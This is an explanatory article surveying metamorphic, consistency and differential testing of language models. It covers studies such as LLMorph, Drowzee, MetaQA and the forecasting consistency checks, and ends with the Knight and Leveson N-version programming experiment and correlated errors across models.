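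Cho and colleagues tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, a fine-tuned version of the open model Mixtral. All three models are now old, so their violation rates are out of date, but the study is still useful for what it shows about the method. It covered four tasks: answering questions about a passage, rating sentiment, deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (natural language inference), and naming the relation between two people or things in a text (relation extraction). They used 1,000 inputs per task and ran 561,267 tests.

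### How LLMorph runs a test

In one inference test, the premise described a man playing and the hypothesis was that he was performing. GPT-4 correctly answered "neutral", since he could have been playing at home. Given a paraphrase of the input, it answered "entailment", meaning that the hypothesis follows from the premise. A paraphrase should not change the answer, so LLMorph reported a violation.

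Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *LLMORPH*, give an example with a smaller change. A passage stated that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question was which geological features glaciers form. GPT-4o answered "unknown", but after LLMorph added some random spaces, it answered "cirque". The researchers count "unknown" as correct on the grounds that a cirque forms glaciers and is not formed by them. (Glaciers do in fact carve cirques, but the instructions allowed only information from the passage, which does not mention this.)

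Ordinary code makes the simple changes, such as adding spaces or appending an unrelated sentence. For paraphrases and other complex changes, Cho and colleagues used Hermes 2, which was also one of the three models under test. They acknowledge that this could bias the results, and made only preliminary checks of the sentences it wrote. Any advantage this gave Hermes 2 can't have been large, because it had the highest violation rate of the three.

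### Deciding whether two answers agree

Inference has only three possible answers, so LLMorph can compare them directly, and it treats two sentiment scores as equal if they are within 0.1. For free text it uses an embedding model, which turns each answer into a list of numbers intended to represent its meaning. The similarity of two lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² · √Σ bᵢ²).

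Suppose the lists had only two numbers each. Then (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, and (3, 4) and (5, 0) a similarity of 15/25 = 0.6. LLMorph treats answers as equivalent if their similarity is above 0.8 and as different if it is below 0.4, so the first pair is equivalent. The second pair is neither, so it violates both a relation that requires the same answer and one that requires a different answer.

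*METAL* (Hyun, Guo and Babar, 2023), an earlier framework, used a single cut-off of 0.6. Cho and colleagues started from that figure and, after inspecting preliminary results, set two separate cut-offs to reduce false positives. As they describe them, however, both cut-offs are stricter than 0.6 and should produce more violations.

The measure also often rated "unknown" as different from a longer answer with the same meaning, which caused 31 per cent of the false positives in question answering. It could miss a real change too, because two sentences that differ only in a date may have very similar embeddings.

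### Violation rates, and the test that changes nothing

The violation rate averaged 18 per cent overall and was 14 per cent for GPT-4, 18 per cent for Llama and 21 per cent for Hermes 2. It varied more between tasks, from 12 per cent for question answering to 32 per cent for relation extraction, and most between metamorphic relations.

| Change to the input | Required output | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
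| Swap two things whose relation runs one way, such as parent and child | The opposite relation | 80% |
| Remove keywords | A different answer | 39% |
| Replace words with their antonyms | A different answer | 27% |
| Replace words with synonyms | The same answer | 19% |
| Insert words | The same answer | 17% |
| Paraphrase the text | The same answer | 17% |
| Add an unrelated sentence at the end | The same answer | 11% |
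| No change | The same answer | 10% |
| Combine "A implies B" and "B implies C" | "A contradicts C" is not allowed | 0% |

The last relation is easy to satisfy because it rules out only one of the three possible answers. The more important result is in the row above, where LLMorph sent exactly the same input twice and the answers failed to match in 10 per cent of tests. Word insertion, which was tested on the four tasks in almost the same proportions, had a violation rate of 17 per cent, so random variation could account for more than half of its violations. Cho and colleagues recommend word insertion as one of their most effective relations. A wrong answer that appears by chance is still wrong, but a developer who blamed the inserted words would often be mistaken about the cause.

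### How many violations were real

Three of the researchers inspected 967 violations and judged 62 per cent of them to be real faults. The design called for three violations from each of 108 combinations of task and relation for each of three models, or 972 in all. (The paper's introduction gives 937 violations and "around 60%", but 967 is closer to the planned total.) This equal sampling gives rare kinds of violation as much weight as common ones, so the 62 per cent does not estimate the share of real faults among all the violations LLMorph reported. It also provides little evidence about individual relations. The researchers inspected at most nine cases for a relation that applied to a single task, such as the swap with the 80 per cent violation rate.

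Faulty transformations were the most common cause of false positives. One relation introduces a spelling mistake and requires the same answer, but it turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which a person might not understand either. A transformation can also change the input too little when the relation requires a different answer. Some relations suit only certain tasks. Replacing a word with a synonym may reasonably raise a sentiment score, but replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about buildings should not affect the answer.

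Other false positives arose because a question had several right answers. For example, a model could answer "son" one time and "successor" the next when asked how Charles I and Charles II were related. This caused 24 per cent of the false positives in relation extraction. Comparing outputs caused no false positives in inference because its answers are fixed labels.

Cho and colleagues conclude that false positives are not much worse for language models than for older language software. Their comparison with 15 earlier studies only partly supports this. Their false-positive rate of 38 per cent is above the highest rate in 11 of those studies, though it is closer to the results for machine translation.

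### Running the failed tests again

Cho and colleagues repeated 99,099 failed tests nine times with the same inputs. Counting the first run, 28 per cent failed all ten times, 62 per cent failed at least six times, and 8 per cent never failed again. They conclude that non-determinism is not a major concern. But they did not repeat the tests that had passed, some of which would presumably have failed on another run. The 10 per cent violation rate for unchanged inputs also suggests that non-determinism is a bigger problem than they think.

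Repetition also did little to separate real faults from false positives. Among the violations that people had inspected, 21 per cent of the real faults and 23 per cent of the false positives failed every time. Of the false positives caused by a bad transformation, 46 per cent failed every time, which makes sense because each run used the same garbled question. Repeating a test helped more with false positives caused by errors in comparing outputs, since the model often worded its answer differently on another run and the two answers then matched.

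### What the labels add

The inputs came from labelled datasets, so Cho and colleagues could check whether each source answer was right.

| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Relation satisfied** | 53% | 27% |
| **Relation violated** | 11% | 10% |

(These are rounded averages over several breakdowns, and the bottom row does not exactly match the overall violation rate of 18 per cent.)

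The source answer was wrong in 37 per cent of tests, and the relations missed about 73 per cent of these errors. Usually the model was wrong about the follow-up input in a similar way. The share missed was higher for GPT-4, the best model, at 81 per cent, than for Hermes 2, at 72 per cent. Some of the "wrong" answers may have been right, because LLMorph used the same similarity measure to compare free text with the labels. In relation extraction it counted 87 per cent of source answers as wrong, which is hard to believe. But even in inference, where the answers are fixed labels, the relations missed 79 per cent of the wrong source answers.

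A violation is also a weak sign that the source answer is wrong. The source answer was wrong in about 48 per cent of violations, compared with 37 per cent of all tests.

In the 11 per cent of tests in the bottom-left cell, the model answered the source input correctly but gave an inconsistent answer to the follow-up. Metamorphic testing may have found faults here that the labels missed. Cho and colleagues present this as the main benefit of the method, since it needs no extra labelling. But the cell includes false positives. If 62 per cent of these violations were real, the share of tests with real faults that the labels missed would be closer to 7 per cent.

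### METAL's attempt to score the changes

METAL tested three even older models (Google's PaLM, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small version of Llama 2) on six tasks, with 13 kinds of change. Besides wrong answers, Hyun and colleagues measured how much response times changed, how much answers varied when an input was repeated 20 times, and whether an answer changed when the prompt mentioned the user's gender, age, race or sexual orientation.

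Some of the altered texts made no sense. Replacing synonyms turned "What's really bad for the body but people keep doing it?" into "What's truly regretful for the dead body simply people go along set it?" A model will probably answer the second question differently, so ranking relations by violation rate alone would favour the worst transformations. The researchers therefore multiplied each relation's violation rate by a score for the quality of its altered texts. A relation with a violation rate of 50 per cent and a quality of 0.4 scores 0.20, which ranks it below a relation with a rate of 30 per cent and a quality of 0.9, at 0.27.

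The quality score depends mainly on embedding similarity, so it can penalise gibberish but may overlook a small change that reverses the meaning. Researchers still need to inspect the violations, and Cho and colleagues point out that METAL's researchers did not. Llama 2 violated the relations for summaries 99 per cent of the time, but without inspection there is no way to tell how many of those violations were faults.

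### Logical rewrites and newer models

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, tried to avoid bad transformations by changing the logical form of a text instead of its words. Their program takes reasoning problems that come with a version in formal logic, rewrites that version using a rule that preserves its meaning, and translates the result back into English. For example, "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". The model has to decide whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown given the premises, and its answer should not change after the rewrite.

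They ran 3,091 such pairs on six models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the lowest violation rate, at 20.8 per cent, and DeepSeek Reasoner had the highest, at 29.4 per cent. The rates for o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were 22.1 and 26.8 per cent. These rates are no lower than those in the LLMorph study, but the problems are harder, so the comparison does not show that models have failed to improve. Rewriting the conclusion caused violations in 34 per cent of cases, and renaming things and properties caused them in 33 per cent. In one case, a model answered "true" to a problem about a program that summarises text, then "unknown" when abstract symbols replaced the meaningful names. Adding worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step to the prompt reduced GPT-5.2's rate to 18.6 per cent.

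Zhou and colleagues report that only 1.4 per cent of the violations were false, compared with LLMorph's 38 per cent. Fixed answers and formal rules should help, but the check was also less thorough than LLMorph's. GPT-5.4 screened 360 violations and flagged 54 as doubtful. People examined only those 54 and found four mistranslations and one misread answer. If one in ten of the 306 unflagged violations were also false, the rate would be about 10 per cent. The study also did not count violations caused by random variation between runs as false.

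As in LLMorph's results, the tests here missed many wrong answers. The published rates imply that about 62 per cent of GPT-5.2's wrong source answers and 69 per cent of Claude's produced no violation.

### Agents and retrieval systems

An agent uses tools to carry out a task, and two agents can book the same flight through different steps. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) therefore compares the final state rather than the text. If a tester rewords a request for a flight, the booking system should still hold a confirmed reservation in the right passenger's name.

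Gupta tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9 per cent with the original requests (5 failures in 160 runs) to 88.1 per cent with paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through (19 failures in 160). The runs repeat the same 20 tasks, and half of them included deliberate tool failures, so they provide weaker evidence than 160 independent tests would. The benchmark also needs a program that checks the final state of each task. This oracle lets it detect an agent that fails both versions of a request, which a purely metamorphic test would miss.

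*Reliability* in this sense concerns only whether the task succeeds. Zheng and colleagues' NoD-DGMT looks for household robots that succeed inefficiently. It changes the scene or the starting position in a simulator and reports a violation if the robot then finds a more efficient plan than its original one. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) examines the agent's reasoning as well as its solution. This could reveal a right answer with bad reasoning, but sound arguments can differ, so differences in reasoning need more careful inspection than differences in a booking. Terragni proposes another relation for multi-agent systems, in which calling the agents in a different order should not, under suitable conditions, change the final answer.

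Retrieval systems look up documents and pass them to a language model, so a fault may lie in either step. MeTMaP, another program in the survey by Zheng and colleagues, tests the search step with groups of three sentences. A sentence should match one with the same meaning more closely than one that merely looks similar, but the search often matched the similar-looking sentence more closely. Both these systems and LLMorph compare embeddings, so LLMorph may make the same mistake when it compares answers. In another study covered by the survey, Oliveira and colleagues found that small demographic changes to the input violated up to a third of their relations for retrieval systems.

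### Models that write and check code

Terragni expects fewer false positives with code, because a tester can run it. One method in the survey paraphrases a programming request, has the model write a program for each version, and runs the programs on the same random inputs. The outputs should match even if the code differs. Ambiguous requests can still cause false positives. If the request is to sort a list of names, one program may put capital letters first and another may ignore case, and both may be acceptable.

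To test a model that looks for bugs in existing code, testers usually rename variables or add code that never runs. Neither change should affect whether the model reports a bug, but both are easy to get wrong. If a program sets "total" to 10 and "count" to 3, then returns total − count, the result is 7. If a tester renames "count" to "total", the second value overwrites the first and the program returns 0. Zheng and colleagues cite a study of defect detectors which found that many publicly shared transformations altered what the code did. Running the program's own tests before and after the change would catch some of these mistakes.

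Such changes can also expose memorisation. In a study the survey describes, De Koning and colleagues rewrote programs from two public bug collections without changing their behaviour, then asked models to repair them. Performance fell more where the models showed signs of having seen the original code in training. A high repair rate on the unchanged programs may therefore partly reflect memorisation.

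## Detecting factual and logical contradictions in large language models

Most of LLMorph's relations compare two versions of the same text, but relations can also test whether a model's answers about different statements are consistent. If a model's answers place the Louvre in Paris and Paris in France, another answer should not place the Louvre outside France. If a model gives an event a 70 per cent chance of happening, it should give a 30 per cent chance of the event not happening. Researchers have used factual relations to look for false statements, often called hallucinations, and logical ones to test forecasts that nobody can check yet.

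### Deriving questions from known facts

*Drowzee* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that starts from Wikidata, a public database of facts linked to Wikipedia. Each fact is a triple of a subject, a relation and an object. The researchers collected about 1.6 million triples, and Drowzee applies logical rules to them to derive new facts. For example, the facts that the Louvre is in Paris, Paris is in France, and France is in Europe form a short chain.

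1. Transitivity combines the first two facts into "The Louvre is in France".
2. A second use of transitivity gives "The Louvre is in Europe".
3. Inversion gives "Europe contains the Louvre".
4. Negation marks "The Louvre is not in Europe" as false.

Symmetry, which swaps subject and object, applies to "is different from" but not to "is in". A fifth kind of rule combines the other four.

Drowzee inserts the derived facts into templates. "Is it true that the Louvre is located in Europe?" should get the answer "yes", and "It is impossible for the Louvre to be located in Europe. Am I right?" should get "no". The model also has to list the facts it used, because a right answer can be based on false ones. Llama 2 correctly answered that the Russian general Dmitry Karbyshev and the physicist Louis Bernacchi had served in the same war, but it also said that Karbyshev, who died in 1945, was born in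 1960 and took part in the Chechen wars.

Drowzee extracts triples from the model's reasoning and compares their entities and relations with those in the reference facts. The similarity of two sets of entities is the number they share divided by the number that appear in either. If the similarity of either the entities or the relations is below 0.8, Drowzee reports a hallucination. For example, if the reference facts name the Louvre, Paris, France and Europe, an answer that leaves out France but names the other three scores 3/4 = 0.75. By this formula, Drowzee would report a hallucination even though every statement in the answer is true. Li and colleagues found no misclassified answers among the 270 they used to set the threshold, so such cases may be rare.

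The method depends on Wikidata being correct, since the rules turn a false fact into more false facts. The paper's own example of negation starts from the false statement that Haruki Murakami won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature, so the rule marks the true statement "Murakami did not win" as false. Because Drowzee compares each answer with a known one, it is an automatic source of labelled questions rather than a metamorphic test. The comparison also lets it detect a false answer that a model gives every time.

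Li and colleagues used Drowzee to test six models, all now old, on 7,200 questions. Hallucination rates ranged from 24.7 per cent for GPT-4 to 59.8 per cent for the worst model. Questions derived by transitivity caused the most hallucinations. Drowzee counts "I don't know" as correct, so a model that always gave that answer would have a hallucination rate of zero.

The researchers estimate that 99.6 per cent of the hallucinations Drowzee reports are real, but they calculated this figure from Laplace's rule of succession and not from a separate check. The rule estimates the chance of another success after n successes in a row as (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 271/272, or 99.6 per cent, when n is 270. The 270 successes were the same cases the researchers had used to choose the threshold. On 100 hand-checked cases, Drowzee had a success rate of 100 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for FActScore,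 which splits a text into single facts and looks each one up, and 82 to 89 per cent for the evaluation methods of three benchmarks. The researchers do not report recall, the share of all wrong answers that a method detects.

### Asking a model about its own answer

MetaQA, presented by Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, needs no database. It works in four steps:

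1. The model answers a question in a short sentence.
2. The same model rewrites the answer as several statements with the same meaning and several with the opposite meaning.
3. In separate requests, the model judges whether each statement is true, and may answer "not sure".
4. MetaQA gives one point for each restatement the model rejects, one for each opposite it accepts and half a point for each "not sure", then divides the total by the number of statements.

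A score of 0.5 or more counts as a hallucination. In one test, a model's false claim that people use about 10 per cent of their brains scored 0.75. With ten statements, a model would get this score if it rejected four of five restatements, accepted three of five opposites and was unsure about another, which gives (4 + 3 + 0.5)/10. One of the supposed opposites, "90% of their brains are typically unused by humans", makes the same false claim.

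MetaQA makes its follow-up inputs from the model's output, as the 1998 list-search example did. Zheng and colleagues allow for this in their definition of metamorphic testing.

Yang and colleagues compared MetaQA with SelfCheckGPT, which repeats the original question and measures whether the new answers support the first. The model usually repeated the brain myth, so SelfCheckGPT's score was only 0.2. The full comparison used 1,582 questions from three datasets. The table gives averages for three of the four models tested. Precision is the share of flagged answers that were wrong.

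| Model | MetaQA precision | MetaQA recall | SelfCheckGPT precision | SelfCheckGPT recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 50.4% | 62.5% | 30.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.5% | 68.6% | 65.4% | 37.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.5% | 32.8% | 52.1% | 14.7% |

MetaQA detected many more wrong answers than SelfCheckGPT, but it still missed about half of GPT-4o's and two thirds of Mistral's. The researchers claim higher precision for every model, but the GPT-3.5 figures contradict this.

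A simpler baseline would have been to flag every answer as wrong. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, 55 per cent of GPT-3.5's answers were wrong, so flagging all of them gives a precision of 55 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent. The resulting F1 score, 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R, is 0.71, almost the same as MetaQA's 0.717. MetaQA did much better than this baseline with GPT-4o, which was wrong only 28 per cent of the time, scoring 0.66 compared with 0.44.

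When the answer and the later judgements conflict, MetaQA always treats the answer as wrong. This explains some of its false positives, because a model can answer correctly and then wrongly reject a restatement of that answer. MetaQA used about fifteen times as many tokens as answering the question alone, slightly fewer than SelfCheckGPT used.

### Chess, forecasts and legal judgments

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, studied tasks where people cannot judge individual answers well, such as chess, which computers play better than any human. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, rates a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). Nobody knows the right rating for most positions, but even a beginner can see that some pairs of positions should have matching ratings.

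| Relation | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board with no pawns or castling | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the move the program recommends | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Each test used 200,000 or 400,000 positions, so even the lowest rates can represent real failures. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because White could now force checkmate.

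Letting Leela examine eight times as many positions before each rating reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm that searched for inconsistent boards found several times as many large failures as random sampling, but fewer differences above 0.05, so it was useful mainly for finding rare, serious errors.

Fluri and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 make consistent forecasts. A forecast should not change when the question is reworded, and the predicted 100-metre world record should never get slower in later years. Bayes' rule requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A), since each product is the probability that A and B both happen. The table shows how often the violation score exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

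| Relation | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation sum to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities change only in the possible direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The Bayes' rule figures look worst partly because of the scoring. Fluri and colleagues scored Bayes' rule by the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 gives a score of 0.2. They scored negation by the difference itself, so the same score requires a difference of 0.2. GPT-4's high rate on Bayes' rule therefore does not show that it is five times worse at conditional probabilities than at negation.

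The legal tests included bail decisions for 1,560 real suspects. The researchers made ten altered versions of each suspect's record, some better and some worse. In 78 cases (5 per cent), GPT-3.5 denied bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was worse. Another model predicted whether a case involved a human-rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed its prediction, but when the researchers reworded the fact the model gave most weight, half of its "no violation" predictions changed.

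### Pricing an inconsistency as a bet

A tester who wants to combine violation scores from different relations needs a common unit. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.5. Suppose also that these are its prices for two tickets, one paying $1 if the claim is true and the other paying $1 if it is false. A trader who sells the model both tickets receives $1.20 and later pays out $1, for a certain profit of 20 cents. At fixed prices, the trader could repeat this forever, so Paleka and colleagues imagine a market in which trading changes the price. A trader who moves a ticket's price from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) if the ticket pays out, and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it does not.

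The best strategy moves the prices to 0.6044 and 0.3956, which sum to 1.

| | Profit on the claim | Profit on the negation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | ln(0.6044/0.7) = −0.147 | ln(0.6044/0.5) = 0.190 | 0.043 |
| Claim is false | ln(0.3956/0.3) = 0.277 | ln(0.3956/0.5) = −0.234 | 0.043 |

For any forecasts p for the claim and q for its negation, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

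V is zero when p + q = 1. Paleka and colleagues count a violation when V reaches 0.01, roughly its value for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6. An error of the same size produces a larger V near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but V is about 0.057. This is reasonable because forecasts of 1 per cent and 11 per cent imply very different odds.

### Inconsistency as a predictor of forecasting error

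Paleka and colleagues applied ten relations to forecasters built from eight language models. They compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its forecasts and the outcomes (1 if an event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The questions came from prediction websites and news articles, and the researchers knew their outcomes, which were too recent to be in the models' training data.

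| Relation | Correlation with error, website questions | Correlation with error, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| A claim and its negation sum to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording leaves the forecast unchanged | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, but the negation check did not, since less consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate on the news questions. A second measure of inconsistency, based on standard deviations instead of profit, gave higher combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

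Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the two should correlate somewhat. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with forecasting error, only slightly below those of the combined betting measure. Some high correlations may also be due to chance, since there were so few forecasters and so many relations. The correlations concern the ranking of whole forecasters and do not show that an inconsistent pair of forecasts is less accurate than a consistent pair from the same model.

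One of the models, o1-mini, was an early reasoning model, a type that works through a problem at length before answering. It violated the negation relation in 58 per cent of tests on website questions and 52 per cent on news questions. Newer reasoning models, such as DeepSeek Reasoner, still contradicted themselves in the LGMT experiments of 2026. The LGMT problems had definite answers, so the violation rates are not comparable with o1-mini's, but the results show that longer reasoning has not eliminated contradictions.

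### What a contradiction proves

If a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation, at least one forecast is wrong, but Fluri and colleagues stress that the contradiction does not show which. If the claim's correct probability is 0.7, only the second forecast is wrong; if it is 0.5, only the first is; and if it is 0.9, both are. A tester needs other evidence to decide. In the chess example, the checkmate threat showed that Leela's first rating was wrong, but for a forecast a tester may have to wait years.

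Random variation can produce contradictions without any misunderstanding of logic. Suppose a model's forecasts for a claim and its negation average 0.5 each, but each varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their sum then has a standard deviation of 0.07 and differs from 1 by at least 0.1 about 16 per cent of the time. If each forecast had a standard deviation of 0.1, this would happen 48 per cent of the time, which is close to the 53 per cent rate at which o1-mini violated the negation relation. o1-mini violated the rewording relation about as often (56 per cent), as one would expect if its forecasts were unstable in general and negation caused it no special difficulty.

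Fluri and colleagues measured the effect of randomness by asking the same question four times, and found that it explained less than 20 per cent of the large violations of the rewording relation. They had also taken the median of several answers to reduce random variation.

Flawed questions can make sensible forecasts look contradictory. The title of one question published by Paleka and colleagues asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars "before 2030", but the detailed rules accept a landing up to 31 December 2030. A landing in June 2030 would make the answer "no" by the title and "yes" by the rules. A model that followed the title for this question and the rules for its negation could give two sensible forecasts that did not sum to 1. The researchers used GPT-4o to screen questions for such mismatches, but this screening will not catch all of them, so some of the violations may be false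 positives.

### Training for consistency

Training a model to satisfy these relations might make its answers more consistent without making them more accurate. For example, a forecaster that answers 50 per cent to every question satisfies the negation and rewording relations perfectly, but its answers give no information about which events are more likely.

Neither group trained a model in this way, but both tried easier substitutes. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Its large negation violations fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but its rewording violations rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent and its Bayes' rule violations from 58.8 to 68.6 per cent. The Bayes' rule increase was only five of 51 cases, so it may be due to chance. Telling the model to convert each question to a standard wording did not clearly reduce even the rewording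 violations.

Paleka and colleagues used their program, ArbitrageForecaster, to adjust GPT-4o mini's forecasts without changing the model itself. The program generates related questions, collects the model's forecasts and replaces them with the prices that the trader would choose. In the earlier example, it would change 0.7 to about 0.60. Repeating the adjustment made the forecasts steadily more consistent on the relations it used, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other relations.

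The correction works like an average of two estimates, so it helps accuracy when their errors point in opposite directions. Suppose the first forecast puts the claim at 0.7 and the forecast for the negation implies 0.5. Averaging helps if the right probability is 0.6, but if it is 0.9, both estimates are too low and the correction moves the first one further away. The lack of improvement in accuracy suggests that the model's errors often point the same way, though the experiments covered only a few combinations of relations.

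Paleka and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found little or no correlation between accuracy and consistency on reworded questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. For training, they suggest using a random selection of relations for each question, or a second model that looks for relations the first is likely to violate. Either would make it harder to satisfy the tests with a trick such as always answering 50 per cent. They have published 3,000 consistency tests on questions that resolve by 2028, when researchers will be able to compare the models' consistency with their accuracy.

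## When models are consistent and wrong

A forecaster can satisfy the rules of probability and still be badly wrong, because consistency relations compare its forecasts only with each other, not with what happens. Suppose it rains in a city on 30 per cent of days, and a forecaster gives rain a 90 per cent chance every day. It gives dry weather 10 per cent, so the two forecasts sum to 1, and its answers stay the same when the question is reworded. Its Brier score is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57, more than twice the 0.25 of a forecaster that always answers 50 per cent.

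### Wrong functions that satisfy the relation

Let f be the correct function and g the program under test. A metamorphic test compares g only with itself, so it cannot distinguish f from any other function that satisfies the relation. For an invariance relation, f(T(x)) = f(x), such functions are easy to construct. Take any rule h that replaces one label with another, and let g(x) = h(f(x)). Then

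g(T(x)) = h(f(T(x))) = h(f(x)) = g(x),

so g passes on every input. If h turns every label into "cat", g is a constant classifier. If h swaps "3" and "5", g mislabels every 3 and every 5 and still passes.

More tests of the same kind may not reveal that a consistent model is wrong. Suppose a tester takes 20 pictures of digits and makes 50 altered copies of each. An invariance test requires only that each picture have the same label as its copies. With ten possible labels, 10²⁰ ways of labelling the pictures meet that requirement, and only one of them is right. Making 500 copies of each picture would not rule out any of the wrong ones.

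Trained models often give answers that are consistent but wrong. In 27 per cent of tests in the LLMorph study, the source answer was wrong but the metamorphic relation still held.

### Errors that two models share

A differential test misses an error when both systems give the same wrong answer. Take two classifiers, A and B, that choose between two labels and are each wrong on a share p of inputs. With only two labels, they must agree whenever both are wrong. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

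P(both wrong) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p).

A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means the models err on exactly the same inputs. The table uses p = 10 per cent.

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 1% | 6.4% |
| Only A wrong | 9% | 3.6% |
| Only B wrong | 9% | 3.6% |
| Inputs on which they disagree | 18% | 7.2% |
| Share of A's errors that disagreement exposes | 90% | 36% |
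| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.9% |

In general, disagreement reveals a fraction (1 − p)(1 − ρ) of each model's errors. The models are equally accurate in both columns, but the correlated pair disagrees less often, which a tester without labels could easily mistake for higher accuracy.

When there are more than two possible answers, two wrong models may give different answers, and the test will report the difference. If B is wrong on half of the inputs that A gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as A on 60 per cent of those, the test misses 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 per cent of A's errors.

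### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Engineers once hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority's output. Some engineers also proposed running two versions on many test inputs and accepting the output wherever they agreed, which is differential testing. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption behind both ideas.

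Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs. They checked the outputs against those of another program that had already undergone several million tests. The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs.

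The programs' failures were far from independent. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, calculates that two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs by chance. They did so on 1,255, including two on which eight programs failed. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed on 936. By chance, they would have shared 0.3 failures, but the Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs where the Virginia program failed. A differential test of this pair could have exposed the Virginia program's failures only where the two wrong outputs differed.

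Several students made the same mistakes. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can calculate the angle at one of them, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson blamed a weak understanding of geometry, since the specification was clear on this point.

Critics argued that a more disciplined development process would have prevented the shared failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* cites a NASA study of 20 other programs, which also failed together more often than expected by chance. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that calculations that assumed independent failures could overstate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the technique was useless.

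*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI coding agents. Of 69 attempts in Pascal, Python and Rust, 48 passed the 200 tests. On the million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Changing the programming language often made no difference, since 81 of the 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

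The most common fault was in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault wrongly outputs "no" when checking whether the points fit in a circle of radius 6.

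### The same wrong answer from different language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used published results from two leaderboards to measure how often two language models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
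| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but some unrelated models also agreed very often. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

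These percentages do not account for how often both models are wrong, so they do not give the share of errors that a differential test would miss. The random baseline is also too low, because models choose some wrong options more often than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore adjusts for how strongly each question's wrong options attract other models. The adjustment helps explain why models agree, but a differential test misses the error whenever both models give the same wrong answer, whatever the reason.

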